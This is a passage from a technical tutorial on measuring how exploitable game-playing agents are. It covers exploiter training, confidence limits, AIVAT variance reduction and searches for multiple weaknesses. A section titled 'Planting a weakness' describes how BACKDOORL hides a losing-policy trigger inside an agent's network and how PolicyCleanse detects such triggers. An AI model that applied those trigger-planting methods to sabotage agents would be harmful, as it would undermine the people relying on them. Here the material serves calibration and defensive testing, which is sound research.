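Training several exploiters from different random starts helps, because some may find the follow-up early. More random exploration also helps but slows learning. A more direct remedy is to block the first exploit and train again. The researcher must then play the new exploiter against the original agent. Wang and colleagues found the cyclic attack only after patching KataGo against the passing trick, and they then played it against the unpatched KataGo.

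### Too little memory and imperfect networks

An exploiter may need information that its input leaves out. Suppose a game is ten rounds of rock-paper-scissors. The frozen agent plays at random in the first nine rounds and repeats its own first move in the tenth. A best response wins the last round every time and averages 1 point per game. An exploiter that sees only the previous five rounds averages zero, however long it trains. Giving the exploiter the full history, or a network with a memory, solves the problem in principle. Retraining with a longer input shows whether memory was the limit, provided the longer input doesn't make learning much harder.

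*Red Teaming with Mind Reading* (2022) gives the exploiter access to the frozen agent's internal state, meaning the numbers inside its network as it plays. In a two-player football simulator, exploiters with this access were better at finding weaknesses than those without it. If the agent's network has a memory, the internal state also summarises earlier events that the exploiter may not have stored.

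In a game with hidden information, however, giving the exploiter access to the agent's internal state can invalidate the lower bound. A poker agent's network computes this state from its cards, so the exploiter might be able to infer the cards. The access is safe only when the internal state depends solely on information the exploiter could legally have.

An exploiter can also miss a weakness when it has all the information it needs. A neural network generalizes to new situations by treating similar ones alike, but this can average out a narrow weakness. Suppose the exploiter's network can't distinguish two poker situations. In the first, which occurs 95% of the time, calling loses 1 chip. In the second, calling wins 10. Calling in both averages $0.95 \times (-1) + 0.05 \times 10 = -0.45$ chips, so the exploiter folds in both and earns nothing. A best response would call only in the rare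 situation and earn an average of 0.5 chips.

The size of this error depends heavily on the game. Against a random player in Leduc poker, the 2020 exploiter's share of the exact value was 14 percentage points lower with a network than with a table. In Liar's Dice, it was only three points lower (94.2% instead of 97.4%). In a large game, a researcher can train a larger network and see whether the winnings rise.

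### Wrong predictions and missing moves

The chess runs may also have failed because the exploiter mispredicted the frozen agent's replies. As in Go, it predicted them with the agent's policy head alone. In chess, the policy head couldn't beat even level 0 Stockfish, although the full agent could beat level 5. The published runs don't separate this cause from the lack of wins. A researcher can test for it as Wang and colleagues did, by letting the exploiter simulate the agent's search in a few important positions and checking whether the exploiter then chooses better moves.

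An exploiter with a restricted set of moves may be unable to reach a weakness. Many poker programs plan for only a few bet sizes and treat any other bet as if it were one of those. This rounding can cause expensive mistakes. If an opponent bets 70 chips and the program responds as though the bet were 50, it will call too often. An exploiter that can bet only the sizes the program planned for never triggers this mistake, however long it trains.

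It is better to train exploiters with several different sets of bets than to allow every bet at once. Local best response sometimes won less when it had more bets available, and a learning exploiter has to spread its practice over all the bets it is allowed. If one set produces much higher winnings than the others, the exploiters trained with the other sets clearly missed weaknesses.

### Settings borrowed from another task

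Researchers often take an exploiter's settings from the algorithm that trained the agent, although finding an exploit is a different problem. For example, many self-play algorithms add an *entropy bonus*, a reward for choosing moves more randomly, but there is always a best response that doesn't randomise. If the bonus has weight $\alpha$, an exploiter that maximises its payoff plus the bonus in a single-move game chooses each move with probability proportional to $e^{u/\alpha}$, where $u$ is the move's expected payoff. Against the rock-heavy agent with $\alpha = 0.2$, it would play paper 73% of the time, rock 21% and scissors 6%. Even with unlimited training, it would win about 0.17 per game, while a best response would win 0.25.

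Holeček and Lisý avoided this problem when they tested agents trained with NashDreamer. They trained PPO exploiters with the settings from their version of magnetic mirror descent, but removed the entropy bonus, which had a weight of 0.2, and a separate penalty. This change lets an exploiter commit fully to its best move, but also removes an incentive to explore.

In the chess runs, the researchers used AlphaZero's published settings without tuning because each experiment took so much compute. Each ran for a day, using 64 of Google's TPU chips to play the games and four more to train the network. Researchers could choose settings with less compute by tuning the exploiter on mid-sized games for which Rudolph and colleagues provide exact answers. The training budget is harder to transfer, since weaknesses may be much harder to find in a larger game.

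### Repeated runs and a comparison with the agent itself

Holeček and Lisý tested their agents in two games too large for exact calculation. One was Goofspiel with 13 cards, in which players learn who won each round but not which card the opponent played. The other was Battleship on a 5×5 board with three ships per side. They compared magnetic mirror descent with regularised Nash dynamics (RNaD), which adjusts the rewards to keep a policy close to a reference policy that it updates periodically. They also ran each algorithm inside NashDreamer, on a mixture of real and simulated games.

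Holeček and Lisý trained ten PPO exploiters per seat for each agent. Every exploiter trained for 3,000 steps of 64 games each, a tenth as many steps as the longest-trained agents, and then played 100,000 evaluation games. To estimate NashConv, they took the best of the ten results in each seat and added the two together. Five training methods, ten agents per method, two games and three stages of training required 6,000 exploiters in total, which helps explain why each one trained so briefly.

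The table shows the estimates for the fully trained agents, along with what they would have been if Holeček and Lisý had averaged the ten exploiters instead of taking the best.

| Training method | Goofspiel: best of ten | Goofspiel: average | Battleship: best of ten | Battleship: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnetic mirror descent | 0.732 | 0.684 | 1.022 | 0.831 |
| The same, inside NashDreamer | 0.763 | 0.708 | 0.817 | 0.612 |
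| RNaD | 0.356 | 0.279 | 1.155 | 0.937 |
| RNaD, also reusing stored games | 0.499 | 0.434 | 1.223 | 1.007 |
| RNaD inside NashDreamer | 0.168 | 0.093 | 1.169 | 0.912 |

The gap between the best and average results shows how unreliable a single run can be. Against the least exploitable Goofspiel agents, a typical exploiter found only about 55% of what the best of ten found. Taking the best introduces a small bias, but with 100,000 evaluation games per exploiter, luck can't explain gaps of this size.

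Holeček and Lisý also compare each exploiter with a copy of the agent. The copy is itself a possible exploiter, so a best response must earn at least as much as the copy does. They flag a result if

$$u_i(\rho_i, \pi_{-i}) < u_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}).$$

If an exploiter scores worse than a copy of the agent would, by more than the margin of error, it has certainly missed a better response. Checking for this takes almost no extra work. The check would have flagged the failed chess runs, because a copy of the agent would score half the points and an exploiter that can't win scores less.

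No best-of-ten result in the table fails this test. The only average that fails is for RNaD inside NashDreamer in Goofspiel, where the exploiters fell short against two of the ten agents. This method also has the lowest estimated NashConv in the table, and part of its apparent advantage could come from weaknesses that exploiters need more than 3,000 steps to find. Holeček and Lisý warn that their estimates are comparable only with others made with the same budget.

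Passing the test shows very little. A copy of the rock-heavy agent averages zero against the original, so an exploiter that wins 0.01 per game passes, although 0.25 is available. Ten runs of the same algorithm can also all miss the same weakness. In NashDreamer's tests, the ten exploiters for one seat played a total of 1.92 million training games. Playing every game at random would have given them only an 18% chance of finding the ten-move sequence even once.

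### Agreement between different learners

Using different algorithms reduces the risk that all the exploiters fail for the same reason. In *Mean-Field Diffuser*, Li, Wang and Jin (2026) took the best of three learners to test policies for very large groups of agents, measuring how much one agent could gain by changing its policy while the others kept theirs. Their games are not two-player zero-sum, but the method of training a best response is the same.

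One exploiter learned with PPO, another with REINFORCE, an older and simpler algorithm of the same type, and the third looked one step ahead and chose the action with the highest estimated value. Each trained on 50,000 simulated episodes, and the researchers checked that its result had changed by less than 1% over the last 50 of about 200 training rounds. PPO and the one-step learner each reached at least 97% of REINFORCE's result in two of the games and at least 94% in the third game, a battle between two teams on a grid.

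Li and colleagues correctly say that this procedure gives a lower bound, but a caption in the paper also calls the bound "tight", which the learners' agreement does not establish. In one of the two games with the closest agreement, each agent chooses once between two actions, so almost any learner would find the better one. If a harder game had contained the ten-move weakness, each learner would have had about a 0.5% chance of finding it in 50,000 random episodes. The probability that all three missed it, and therefore agreed perfectly, would have been about 98.5%.

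Disagreement between exploiters is more informative than agreement, because if one clearly wins more than another against the same agent, the weaker one is not a best response. Milec and colleagues used such a comparison to show that ISMCTS-BR had missed some of the possible winnings against Slumbot. Researchers can make disagreement more likely by choosing methods that explore differently, such as a search exploiter and a PPO exploiter. Pairing REINFORCE with PPO helps less, because both depend on trying the right moves by chance and then reinforcing them.

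### Larger budgets and different starting points

Plotting an exploiter's winnings against its training budget shows whether it was still improving when training stopped. If it was, the lower bound is almost certainly loose. *Beyond Reasoning* measured each of Solly's exploiters every 5,000 steps, which gives 200 points per curve. It helps to publish the whole curve, because the average of the last ten points covers only the final 5% of training and can't show whether an exploiter has levelled off or is still improving slowly.

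A flat curve is harder to interpret. An exploiter looking for the ten-move sequence would show no improvement for millions of games, and then its winnings would jump. The cyclic exploiter's late success against KataGo followed a similar pattern. Doubling the budget several times gives the exploiter more chances to make such a jump, but no number of doublings rules out a later one.

Exploiter training may also miss weaknesses because of where it starts. An exploiter that starts with the agent's own weights can already play the game, and it wins about half its games from the start of training if neither side has an advantage. In the two-player Diplomacy experiments, this exploiter did much better than one that had only black-box access to the agent.

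However, an exploiter that starts from the agent's network also starts with the agent's misjudgements. If it started from KataGo's network, it would at first share KataGo's mistaken confidence that the ring of stones is safe, so its search would avoid the positions that lead to the cyclic attack. The exploiter that found the attack started from a random network, which did not have this misjudgement. Training from both starting points is therefore worth the extra compute, especially if the agent is likely to have a blind spot. Even if the two exploiters win similar amounts, both may have missed the same weakness.

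### Planting a weakness

None of these checks shows whether an exploiter can find a known weakness. To test this in a large game, a researcher can plant a weakness in a copy of the agent, as in the calibration protocol for small games. *BACKDOORL* (2021) describes a way to do so, although its purpose is to show how an attacker could sabotage an agent. The attacker trains one policy to play normally and another to lose as quickly as possible, then combines them so that the agent switches from the first to the second when its opponent makes a particular series of moves. The attacker then trains a single neural network to imitate the combination, so nobody can find the trigger by reading the agent's code.

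Guo, Li and colleagues (2022), in *PolicyCleanse*, trained PPO exploiters to find such triggers in simulated robot contests, including You Shall Not Pass. The exploiter acts for a fixed number of steps and earns a reward whenever the frozen agent does badly. It then stands still for 50 steps and receives a large final reward if the agent fails during that time. The researchers repeated the training under different starting conditions and counted how often the exploiter found a trigger. They report that the method distinguished every sabotaged agent from every normal one.

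This success depended heavily on what Guo and colleagues already knew about the weakness. They had seen that a triggered agent fails even when its opponent does nothing, which is why their exploiter stands still and waits. The reward at every step also makes a long sequence easier to find. A search for unknown weaknesses doesn't have these advantages. Against KataGo, for example, the exploiter had to capture stones, which it couldn't have done by standing still.

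A more general test is to plant triggers of increasing length and train the exploiter as usual against each one. With five options per move, random play takes 25 games on average to find a two-move trigger, 625 for four moves, 15,625 for six and 390,625 for eight. An exploiter that plays 50,000 games at random would usually find the six-move trigger, but would find the eight-move trigger only about 12% of the time. Testing a real exploiter this way would show roughly how long a trigger it can find within its training budget.

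The researcher should also check how the exploiter wins, since it may have found a natural weakness instead of the planted one. The exploiter's winnings against the altered copy are not a lower bound on the original agent's exploitability. Even an exploiter that finds the planted weakness may miss others that depend on hidden cards or require skilful play over many moves. If it repeatedly fails to find a planted weakness worth most of the available reward, its low winnings against the original agent are very weak evidence that the original has no similar weakness.

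## Estimating an exploiter's winnings from a finite number of games

An exploiter's measured winnings can differ from the frozen agent's exploitability for two reasons. The exploiter may earn less than a best response would, and researchers know its true average only from a sample of games. Let $W$ be the exploiter's true average winnings over both seats and $\bar W$ the measured average. Then

$$\text{expl}(\pi) - \bar W = \big(\text{expl}(\pi) - W\big) + \big(W - \bar W\big).$$

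The first bracket is never negative, and only a better exploiter can shrink it. The second can be positive or negative, and it shrinks with more games.

A confidence interval computed from an exploiter's game results covers the exploiter's average winnings, not the agent's exploitability. For example, the exploiter that plays paper 60% of the time and rock 40% wins 0.15 per game on average from the rock-heavy agent, whose exploitability is 0.25. If the measured average is also 0.15, a 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.01 to 0.31 after 100 games and from 0.13 to 0.17 after 10,000. The interval after 100 games includes 0.25 only because it is so wide, and the interval after 10,000 games excludes it.

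### The margin of error for an average

If $n$ independent games have a standard deviation of $s$, the standard error of their average is $s/\sqrt{n}$, and the usual 95% interval is

$$\bar W \pm 1.96\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

A margin of $m$ therefore requires $n = (1.96\,s/m)^2$ games. With a standard deviation of 10 big blinds per hand, a margin of 50 mbb/h requires $(1.96 \times 10 / 0.05)^2$, or about 154,000 hands. Halving the margin requires four times as many. Cutting the standard deviation to a third, with the margin still at 50 mbb/h, reduces the 154,000 hands to about 17,000.

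The standard deviation in no-limit hold'em can exceed 10 big blinds per hand. *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) reports about 26 chips per hand over a million hands between two copies of a simple program. The paper's earlier version (2016) gives the big blind as 2 chips, so the standard deviation was about 13 big blinds, and a margin of 50 mbb/h would take 259,000 hands. The same researchers' results from the 2016 match in which the program DeepStack beat professionals imply a standard deviation of about 24 big blinds.

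An exploiter that often bets everything has an even larger standard deviation. Against the program that always calls, the best response bets 200 big blinds on half its hands and wins three-quarters of those bets. Its standard deviation is about 132 big blinds per hand, so a margin of 50 mbb/h would take 27 million hands. That precision is unnecessary here because the exploiter wins 50 big blinds per hand. After 1,000 hands the margin is about 8 big blinds, which is enough to establish a very large weakness.

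Small edges take far more games. In an earlier example, an exploiter won 60 mbb/h as the dealer and lost 50 in the other seat, which gave a lower bound of 5 mbb/h. At a deviation of 10 big blinds, a margin of 5 mbb/h takes about 15 million hands. If the researcher measures the seats separately, the standard error of the combined result is

$$\tfrac12\sqrt{\frac{s_1^2}{n_1} + \frac{s_2^2}{n_2}},$$

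so a large sample in one seat can't make up for a small one in the other.

The claim that an agent's exploitability is at least $L$ can be false if luck made the exploiter look too good, but not if luck made it look too bad. A lower-bound claim therefore calls for a one-sided limit, which puts the whole 5% risk of error on the side that matters:

$$L = \bar W - 1.645\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

If an exploiter averages 100 mbb/h over 154,000 hands with a standard deviation of 10 big blinds per hand, the two-sided 95% confidence interval is 50 to 150 mbb/h and the one-sided 95% lower limit is 58 mbb/h.

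These formulas assume that the average is roughly normally distributed, which can fail when the result depends on rare hands. Suppose an exploiter wins 0.15 big blinds in 999 hands out of 1,000 and loses 200 in the other. It loses about 0.05 per hand on average, but about 61% of 500-hand matches would not include the large loss. In those matches every hand would show the same profit, so the formula would give a margin of error of zero around a false estimate of 0.15 per hand. The sample has to be large enough for the rare hands to appear many times.

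### Exact limits for win rates

The formula for averages is also unreliable for win rates near 0% or 100%. Wang and colleagues' second exploiter won all 1,048 games against KataGo playing without search, so the measured deviation was zero and the formula gives 100% with no margin of error.

An exact binomial interval, also known as a Clopper–Pearson interval, avoids this problem by using the probabilities of wins and losses directly. After $w$ wins in $n$ independent games, the one-sided 95% lower limit $p_L$ is the win rate at which a result this good or better would happen 5% of the time:

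$$\sum_{k=w}^{n}\binom{n}{k}p_L^k(1-p_L)^{n-k} = 0.05.$$

With 1,048 wins out of 1,048, only one term remains, and $p_L = 0.05^{1/1048}$, or about 99.7%.

Estimates from fewer games are less certain. The same exploiter won 36 of 50 games when KataGo searched with ten million visits per move. If each side played Black equally often, this 72% win rate gives an exploitability lower bound of 0.44. The exact lower confidence limit on the win rate is just under 60%, which reduces the bound to about 0.19.

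When an exploiter wins no games, the upper confidence limit on its win rate $p$ is the useful one. After no wins in 300 games, the 95% upper limit is the solution of $(1-p)^{300} = 0.05$, which is about 1%. This limit applies only to that particular exploiter and does not by itself show how exploitable the agent is. The binomial calculation also requires every game to end in a win or a loss. If draws count as half a point, the researcher has to estimate the average score instead.

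### Taking luck out of the results

Researchers can also reduce the number of games needed by removing some of the luck from each result. The simplest way in card games is to play *duplicate deals*, in which the exploiter and the agent play a deal, then swap seats and play the same cards again. If the exploiter wins 30 chips with the better cards and loses 26 with the worse ones, its average winnings are 2 chips per game.

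The two results from a duplicate deal depend on each other, so the pair counts as one observation. If their correlation is $r$ and each hand has variance $s^2$, the variance of the pair's average is $s^2(1+r)/2$, compared with $s^2/2$ for two unrelated hands. A correlation of −0.8 cuts the variance to a fifth of that for unrelated hands. Duplicate deals reduce variance most when both players would play the same cards similarly, so they help less when the exploiter has an unusual style. The agent must also not remember the first hand when it plays the second.

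A *control variate* is a quantity that tends to rise and fall with the result and whose average the evaluator knows exactly, such as the strength of the exploiter's starting hand. Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, give the standard formula. If $v$ is the result, $w$ the control variate and $\omega$ its known average, the corrected result is

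$$\hat v = v - c\,(w - \omega).$$

The term in brackets averages zero, so subtracting it doesn't change the expected result for any fixed $c$. With the best choice of $c$, the variance falls to $1-\rho^2$ times its original value, where $\rho$ is the correlation between $v$ and $w$. A correlation of 0.9 would leave 19% of the variance.

### How AIVAT works

AIVAT, the action-informed value assessment tool, applies this idea to each chance event in a game and to each move by a player whose policy the evaluator knows. It needs a *value function* $u$, which guesses the exploiter's expected winnings after each possible event. In its simplest form, the corrected result is

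$$Y = X + \sum_h \Big(\sum_a p(a \mid h)\,u(h,a) - u(h,a_h)\Big).$$

Here $X$ is the exploiter's actual winnings, $p(a \mid h)$ is the known probability of event $a$ after history $h$, and $a_h$ is the event that occurred. If the exploiter had good luck at $h$, the bracket is negative and lowers its result; if it had bad luck, the bracket is positive and raises its result.

For example, the frozen poker agent from earlier sections is dealt strong and weak hands equally often. It bets all its strong hands and a third of its weak ones. The exploiter always calls, losing 1 chip to a strong hand and winning 5 from a weak one. If the agent checks, the exploiter wins 1 chip.

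An evaluator might guess that the exploiter will lose 1 chip when the agent's hand is strong and win 1 when it is weak. These guesses average zero, so the evaluator adds 1 chip to the result after a strong deal and subtracts 1 after a weak one.

The next correction covers the agent's choice with a weak hand. Suppose the evaluator guesses that the exploiter will win 4 chips after a bet and 1 after a check. Weighted by the agent's probabilities of betting and checking, these guesses average $\tfrac13 \times 4 + \tfrac23 \times 1 = 2$, so the evaluator subtracts 2 after a bet and adds 1 after a check.

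| Agent's hand and move | Probability | Actual winnings | Deal corrected | Deal and move corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, bets | 1/2 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Weak, bets | 1/6 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Weak, checks | 1/3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Average** | | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| **Variance** | | 4.56 | 2.22 | 0.56 |

Even though the guesses are rough, the average stays the same, because the evaluator weights them by the true probabilities and each correction therefore averages zero. The variance falls to about an eighth of its original value, so about an eighth as many hands give the same margin of error. If every guess were exactly right, the corrected result would be 0.67 in every hand and the variance would be zero.

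A poor value function makes the estimate less precise. If the evaluator wrongly guessed that the exploiter would win 1 chip against a strong hand and lose 1 against a weak one, the corrected results would be −2, 6 and 2. They would still average 0.67, but their variance would be 8.89, so the evaluation would need almost twice as many hands to reach the same precision as with no correction.

Wrong probabilities are more serious because they bias the estimate. Suppose the evaluator uses a probability of one half for the agent betting a weak hand. The guesses after a weak deal average 2.5, so the evaluator subtracts 1.5 after a bet and adds 1.5 after a check. Since the agent checks weak hands twice as often as it bets them, these corrections add 0.25 chips per hand on average. The estimate rises to 0.92, which is not a valid lower bound, and playing more games would not correct it. The probabilities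 must therefore come from the policy that actually plays, not from an imitation of it or from a network whose moves another program later filters.

AIVAT also averages over the private cards that a player with a known policy might have held. In the example, the exploiter can't see the agent's hand, so it calls a bet whether that hand is strong or weak. The agent's hand is strong 75% of the time after a bet, so the evaluator can replace the actual result with the average, $0.75 \times (-1) + 0.25 \times 5 = 0.5$ chips. The result is then 0.5 after every bet and 1 after every check. It still averages 0.67, with a variance of only 0.06, even without a value function. The full method combines this averaging with the corrections. The evaluator makes these calculations after the hand is over, so the exploiter gains no forbidden information.

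AIVAT is well suited to testing an exploiter because the evaluator has the frozen agent's policy and can often read the exploiter's too, if it is a DQN or PPO network. In a match against people, the evaluator knows only the program's policy. If the exploiter runs a slow search before each move, the evaluator can leave the exploiter's moves uncorrected and the estimate remains unbiased.

Training the exploiter can also produce a value function. The ISMCTS-BR network, for example, predicts how games against the agent being exploited will end. Values learned from the agent's self-play may be a worse choice because they can be wrong in the situations where the exploiter wins, as KataGo's were during the cyclic attack.

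### Measured reductions

Burch and colleagues tested AIVAT in no-limit hold'em with a value function from a very small, simplified version of the game. The table converts their standard deviations to big blinds and adds the number of hands each method would need for a margin of error of 50 mbb/h at 95% confidence.

| Method | Standard deviation (big blinds per hand) | Hands needed |
|---|---|---|
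| Actual winnings | 13.0 | 259,000 |
| Chance events corrected | 10.6 | 174,000 |
| The same, also averaging over one player's private cards | 8.0 | 99,000 |
| AIVAT, with one player's policy known | 4.0 | 25,000 |

Burch and colleagues report that in the DeepStack match, where the program's own estimates supplied the values, the correction reduced the standard deviation by 85%, so the same precision required 44 times fewer hands. The published intervals for the whole match suggest a factor nearer 30. Over 44,852 hands, DeepStack won 492 ± 220 mbb/h before correction and 486 ± 40 after. The difference was clearest for individual opponents. Against Dmitry Lesnoy, DeepStack's result was −87 ± 753 before correction and 411 ± 138 after.

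AIVAT can also make estimates of win rates more precise. DeepStack won 14 of 28 tournaments in which play continued until one side ran out of chips. The simple estimate of its win probability was 0.5 ± 0.2. AIVAT, using each player's share of the chips as the value function, gave 0.59 ± 0.018. It would help much less in Go, which has no chance events, and not at all if the exploiter and the agent were both deterministic, because there would be no luck to remove.

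AIVAT helps more when its values fit the players better. In Leduc poker, Burch and colleagues used values from equilibrium play. For two equilibrium players, AIVAT cut the deviation from 3.5 chips to 0.006 using one player's policy. The researchers then replaced one player with an opponent that called or raised at random.

| Policies known to the evaluator | Standard deviation (chips per hand) |
|---|---|
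| None, no correction | 5.76 |
| Random player's only | 2.98 |
| Equilibrium player's only | 1.44 |
| Both | 1.78 |

Knowing both policies gave a larger deviation than knowing only the equilibrium player's, presumably because the values were wrong for many of the random player's moves. The 2.98 result is closest to a test in which the evaluator knows only a weak frozen agent's policy, and even that reduction means just over a quarter as many games are needed.

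*GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) uses AIVAT in a public test with similar access. Language models play no-limit hold'em against GTO Wizard AI, a fixed program close to equilibrium whose policy the organisers know. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, at its highest reasoning setting, won about 290 mbb/h in chips over 5,000 hands. After AIVAT correction, its result was −178 mbb/h with a standard error of 37, so the apparent profit was luck.

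The benchmark's summary table also shows why researchers should say what their error margins represent. It gives ±3.7 big blinds per 100 hands for GPT-5.4 and ±8.6 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Provost and colleagues' detailed results show that the first figure is one standard error and the second is nearly two, so the two estimates differ much less in precision than these margins suggest.

Variance reduction matters most when each game takes a lot of money or computing time. *PokerSkill* (2026), which also tests language models against GTO Wizard AI, reports that AIVAT cuts the variance about thirtyfold compared with uncorrected duplicate results, and that running a leading model costs $70 to $300 per 1,000 hands. At those prices, 150,000 uncorrected hands would cost $10,500 to $45,000 per model, while 5,000 corrected hands would give similar precision for $350 to $1,500. With a slow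 search exploiter, playing fewer hands would save computing time in the same way.

### Choosing after seeing the results

AIVAT's guarantee holds only if the evaluator fixes the value function before seeing the games it will correct. To show what happens otherwise, Kim and Sandholm took 10,000 published hands between human professionals and Pluribus, a six-player poker program, and adjusted the value function to minimise the variance on those same hands. All 14 players then appeared to win more than 2,000 mbb/h, which is impossible in a zero-sum game. With other value functions, the researchers could make any player appear to win or lose with overwhelming statistical significance.

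Kim and Sandholm also tested a value function trained on other hands, which avoids this problem. It was so inaccurate that the standard error for Pluribus rose from 88 mbb/h without correction to 99 with it. They then gave less weight to hands for which the value function was uncertain, and the standard error fell to 75. The weighted correction therefore needs about 27% fewer hands than no correction to reach the same standard error. The 43% reduction they report is relative to the unweighted correction. Weighting can also bias the average if the weights depend on the results, so an unweighted estimate is safer for a lower-bound claim.

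The bias from choosing the best of several checkpoints grows with the number of checkpoints. If 20 equally good checkpoints are tested on separate games, the highest measured win rate is, on average, about 1.9 standard errors too high. Suppose all 20 only break even against the agent, and each plays 10,000 hands with a standard deviation of 10 big blinds per hand. The standard error is 100 mbb/h, so the highest-scoring checkpoint will appear to win about 190 mbb/h on average. The chance that at least one checkpoint has a one-sided 95% lower confidence limit above zero is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%.

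Researchers can use a small number of games to choose a checkpoint, as long as they estimate its winnings from a fresh set, because picking a slightly worse checkpoint loosens the bound but doesn't invalidate it. If playing fresh games is impractical, they can instead subtract 2.81 standard errors from the best result. This gives each of the 20 checkpoints a 0.25% risk of error and keeps the total risk to at most 5%. The same precautions apply when choosing among training runs, bet sizes or exploiters.

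### Games that are not independent

All these sample-size calculations assume independent games. Hands in a poker session may depend on one another if the exploiter adapts to what it has seen. With $m$ hands per session and a correlation of $r$ between any two hands in the same session, $n$ hands carry about as much information as

$$\frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\,r}$$

independent ones. For 100 sessions of 100 hands with a correlation of 0.05, that is 10,000/5.95, or about 1,700 hands. The safe approach is to treat each session as one observation and calculate the standard error from the 100 session averages.

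Identical games are an extreme case. If the exploiter and the agent are both deterministic and the game has no chance events, every game in which they play the same colours will be the same. A thousand wins then provide no more evidence than one, and a binomial interval based on them is meaningless. No interval is needed, because one game with each colour gives the exploiter's exact winnings. The same problem can arise by accident if a program starts every game with the same random seed, the number that determines all its later "random" choices.

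If the exploiter makes fresh random choices in each game, two games that turn out identical by chance still count as independent results. Against a deterministic agent in a game without chance, an exploiter that won once in 1,000 games can also repeat its moves from that win, and so always win with that colour.

Researchers sometimes add random opening moves to make the games differ. The measured winnings then apply to games that start from those openings. The exploiter might lose from most of them and still have a certain win from the normal starting position.

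### Stopping early

If a researcher watches the results come in and stops as soon as the confidence interval excludes zero, an ordinary interval is no longer valid. Its 5% risk of error applies to one sample size chosen in advance, and each extra look is another chance for the interval to exclude zero by luck.

*AV-AIVAT* (Li, Chen and Huang, 2026) measured the effect of repeated checking with 2,000 simulated poker matches in which the true average was zero. A 95% interval was calculated after every hand from the 30th on, and each match stopped when the interval first excluded zero. Within 5,000 hands, 61% of the matches had produced a false claim, half of these by hand 59. Some of the claims were that the player was losing, so a researcher who stops only for apparent winnings would make false claims less often, but probably still in far more than 5% of matches.

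The simplest solution is to fix the number of games in advance. A researcher can also plan a few checks of the results and divide the risk of error among them, for example by using a 99% limit at each of five checks. A *confidence sequence* lets the researcher check after every game and stop at any time. It is a series of intervals, wider than ordinary confidence intervals, with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true average.

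Li and colleagues combine confidence sequences with AIVAT. Their value function can keep learning during the evaluation, as long as it corrects each hand using only what it learned from earlier ones. On 71,439 hands played by language models, AIVAT cut the variance by a factor of 54 in the median test. The uncorrected results needed a median of 74 times as many hands as the corrected ones to reach a margin of one big blind.

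That saving comes from an approximate confidence sequence, whose guarantee holds only as the number of games grows without limit. In the simulated matches with no true effect, it produced false claims 10.4% of the time, about twice the intended rate.

An exact version is available, but it requires a firm limit $B$ on how large a corrected result can be. After $t$ games, its margin at 95% confidence is at least

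$$\frac{4B\ln 40}{t},$$

however small the variance. If $B$ is 200 big blinds, a margin of one big blind takes at least 2,950 hands, and AIVAT's median saving was only a factor of 1.37. Corrections can also make individual results larger than any real win. In Leduc poker, nobody can win more than 13 chips in a hand, but the limit that Li and colleagues prove for corrected results is 117. They have no such proof for no-limit hold'em, so the exact guarantee doesn't yet cover their corrected results there.

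For a margin of 50 mbb/h, the exact method with $B = 200$ would need at least 59,000 hands. A fixed sample with AIVAT would need about 25,000, assuming the deviation that Burch and colleagues measured, but its interval relies on the normal approximation.

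## One exploiter or many

The exploiter with the highest winnings sets the lower bound, so a researcher who wants only the bound can discard the rest. *Adversarial Policies*, for example, kept the best of five exploiters trained with different random seeds against each victim. But a developer who plans to repair the agent also needs to know how many separate weaknesses it has, and the best exploiter's winnings don't show that.

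### An agent with two weaknesses

Suppose an opponent can win an average of 0.6 per game by exploiting one weakness of a frozen agent, or 0.4 by exploiting another, but can't exploit both in the same game. The agent's exploitability is 0.6, and it would still be 0.6 if the agent had only the larger weakness, or if it had twenty smaller ones as well.

Suppose also that each training run finds the larger weakness with probability 0.9 and the smaller one with probability 0.1. Five runs will almost certainly give the right exploitability, because the chance that all five settle on the smaller weakness is 1 in 100,000. But the chance that all five miss the smaller weakness is $0.9^5$, or 59%, and it takes 29 runs to bring that below 5%. If the developer repairs the larger weakness without creating a new one, the agent's exploitability falls only to 0.4, even if the old exploiters no longer win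 anything.

Finding a second weakness can also raise the lower bound, if the exploiter can detect when each one is available. Suppose a public coin flip at the start of each game decides which of the two weaknesses the agent has. An exploiter that targets only the larger one wins 0.6 in half its games and breaks even in the rest, averaging 0.3. One that targets only the smaller averages 0.2. A combined exploiter that conditions on the coin flip averages 0.5. Poker is partly like this, because a best response can exploit different mistakes after different cards and bets.

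### Different seeds

The simplest way to look for other weaknesses is to train again with a new random seed or a different algorithm. But every run maximises the same payoff, and nothing in training measures whether the exploiters differ. *System Neural Diversity* (2023) points out that networks with different parameters don't necessarily behave differently, so exploiters should be compared by the moves they make.

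Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery*, tested the computer-controlled goalie in a development version of Electronic Arts' ice hockey game NHL 26 by training a forward to score against it. In 20 runs with different seeds, the forward learned only two strategies, a snapshot from the left of the goal (9 runs) and a backhand shot from the right (11 runs). If each run had had a 14% chance of finding a different strategy, the chance of finding none in 20 runs would have been only 5%. More runs of the same kind would therefore have been a slow way to find a third strategy.

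Seeds mattered more in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (2020). Vinitsky, Du and colleagues trained controllers for simulated walking robots while an adversary disturbed the robots' movements. A controller trained with one adversary did well against that adversary but very badly against adversaries from other seeds. Controllers trained with three adversaries held up against all of them.

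The researchers explain the failure with the example of a robot that walks east in a side wind. If the wind always comes from the north, the robot learns to lean north, and a wind from the south then knocks it over. Each adversary in the swap test had learned alongside a different controller, so the test shows that a controller can have a large weakness that its own adversary doesn't find. It doesn't show how much adversaries trained from several seeds would vary against one frozen controller.

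### Rewards for new behaviour

Fuchs and colleagues then changed the reward. Their method, RAID, trains exploiters one after another and gives no reward for strategies that resemble earlier ones. After each run, RAID records the exploiter's average shot position and most common shot type over 100 goals. Later exploiters earn nothing for the same type of shot from within 2 metres of that position.

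Within ten rounds, RAID found both of the earlier strategies and eight more. The researchers showed the results of their first run to the game's developers, and six of the strategies matched exploits that human playtesters had already found. One run of 30 rounds took 48 hours on a single PC. To count, a strategy had to score on more than 10% of attempts. All of the run's first ten exploiters did so, but only three of the last eleven did.

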